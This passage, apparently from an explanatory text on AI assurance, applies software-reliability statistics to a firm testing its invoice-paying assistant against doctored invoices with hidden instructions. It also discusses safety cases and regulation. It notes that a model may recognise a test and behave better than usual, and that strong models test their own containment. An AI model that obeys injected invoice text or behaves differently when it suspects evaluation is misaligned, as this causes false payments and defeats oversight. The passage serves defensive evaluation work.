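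Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. To see even one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, and one failure would be far too little evidence for a confident estimate.

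Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed its first six faults. By their estimate, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and each one matters less. In one military system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units, but this required total testing time to grow nearly twelvefold. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

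They also derive a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the firm's assistant has worked for 30 days without a false payment, it has a 50% chance of going another 30 days without one and a 25% chance of going another 90. These probabilities apply only if conditions stay the same, and a thief who has just discovered the firm would change those conditions.

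An observer can claim more than this with good reasons for confidence, such as a simple design, a proof about the code or a developer's record with similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini found each of these weaker than people assume. For example, if a vendor's previous eight products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the ninth has a 90% chance of doing so, or (8 + 1) / (8 + 2). Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aircraft software required.

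Faster computers have since made much larger tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged their basic message still valid. They wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence, contrary to the common belief that they had set a fixed number. When tests are easy to run, they added, doubts about the test itself become more important than the number of trials. By then, industrial standards had incorporated part of the argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of using it to demonstrate extremely high reliability.

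The firm can tolerate an occasional loss of 4,900 euros, so it doesn't need assurance that the chance of failure on each invoice is as low as one in a billion. It can also run a few thousand trials. An agent that could empty the firm's accounts in one step would need a far stronger guarantee than testing could provide.

### Differences between the test and daily use

Every calculation so far assumes that the copy behaves like the assistant in daily use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. At the firm, the team's test invoices might all be clean PDFs, while real merchants also send crooked scans and photographs of crumpled paper. The copy's memory might hold ten suppliers, and the real one 900. These differences may not matter, but 300 clean trials on the copy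 can't show whether they do.

The test may also have failed without anyone noticing. Perhaps the mail filter on the copy deleted half the doctored invoices before the assistant read them, or the ledger check covered the wrong account. If the director believes there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, more clean trials of the same kind cannot remove that doubt. The team can reduce it by mixing in a few invoices known to fool an unprotected copy and confirming from the traces that every invoice arrived.

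Unlike aircraft software, a language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, as the replays of the July 2026 attack suggested for Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose the intake model recognises 240 of the 300 invoices as part of a test and ignores their hidden lines for that reason. Only the other 60 trials then resemble daily use, and the firm's limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If the model recognises all 300, the exercise provides no limit for normal operation.

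The model may recognise the test without saying so in its written reasoning, so a stronger check is to vary how realistic the setting is. The team could run the same doctored invoices in a bare copy of the setting and in one with years of plausible mail and supplier records. If the assistant fails more often in the realistic copy, the team should discard the result from the bare one. If the failure rates match, recognition is less of a concern, although the model may have recognised both copies as tests.

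### When a result expires

A result applies to the version the team tested. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability under change as a separate risk. The model's provider may release a new version, developers may edit the prompts or how the software retrieves documents, and the documents may change. Any of these can alter the product's behaviour even if the application code around the model stays the same. Zhou notes that in regulated fields such as clinical research, a significant shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

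The firm's supplier of PDF software can make such a change without telling anyone, so the firm may not know that its result no longer applies. Frequent updates also make it hard to collect enough trials. If the team spreads its 300 clean trials over ten weekly versions, each version has only 30, and the limit for the latest one is about 10%. Pooling the trials would be reasonable only if the versions behaved alike, which the firm is trying to find out.

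Some results stay valid longer than others. Changing the model does not affect the code that limits payments to 5,000 euros, so the firm can rely on its evidence about that limit until someone edits the harness or the bank tool. Its evidence that the model resists hidden instructions becomes outdated with any new model, and perhaps with a new prompt or tool description. A sensible record therefore lists, next to each result, the changes that would invalidate it.

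### From a result to a decision

Böhme once met representatives of a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. The firm's director is in the same position unless she sets an acceptable loss before the exercise begins. If she waits for the results, she may accept whatever limit the team happened to reach.

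A safety case can make such a decision explicit because it must connect each claim to its evidence. A short one for the firm might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot pay out more than 15,000 euros a day | Analysis of the limit's code; a script that requests the worst tool calls | A change to the harness or the bank tool |
| Invoices like the team's cause a false payment in at most 1% of attempts | 300 clean trials, if they were independent and realistic | A new model, prompt or tool; a better attacker |
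| A clerk notices a false payment by the next working day | Drills with false entries in the ledger | Staff changes; a much larger number of payments |

The first claim doesn't depend on the 300 invoices, and it still holds if the second is wrong. The director can therefore accept a weak result about the model if the firm can bear the loss under the first claim. If the firm wanted to raise the daily limit to a million euros, she would need much better evidence for the second claim, and the table of clean trials shows how soon the number of trials required becomes impractical.

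AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for their own models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

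Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, and it requires one review before staff use a model and another before public release. It also has its strongest models continually test the containment. Continual testing suits a system that keeps changing, because no single exercise stays valid for long. But a model's failure to break out is a clean result like any other, and it may not hold for a more capable successor.

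The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of some models but sets no success rate that they must achieve. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary required under the code, and the company also uses it to meet a Californian law on frontier AI.

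The Act has separate rules, phased in later, for high-risk systems such as those that help select job applicants. Providers of these systems have to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, which is close to what the firm's director should do. They also have to make the systems resilient to outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. But the Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use, and the firm did not develop the model it uses, so the firm probably has no duty under the Act to attack its own assistant. The model's developer may have such a duty, but only for the model, and it has never seen the firm's prompts, memory or bank tool.
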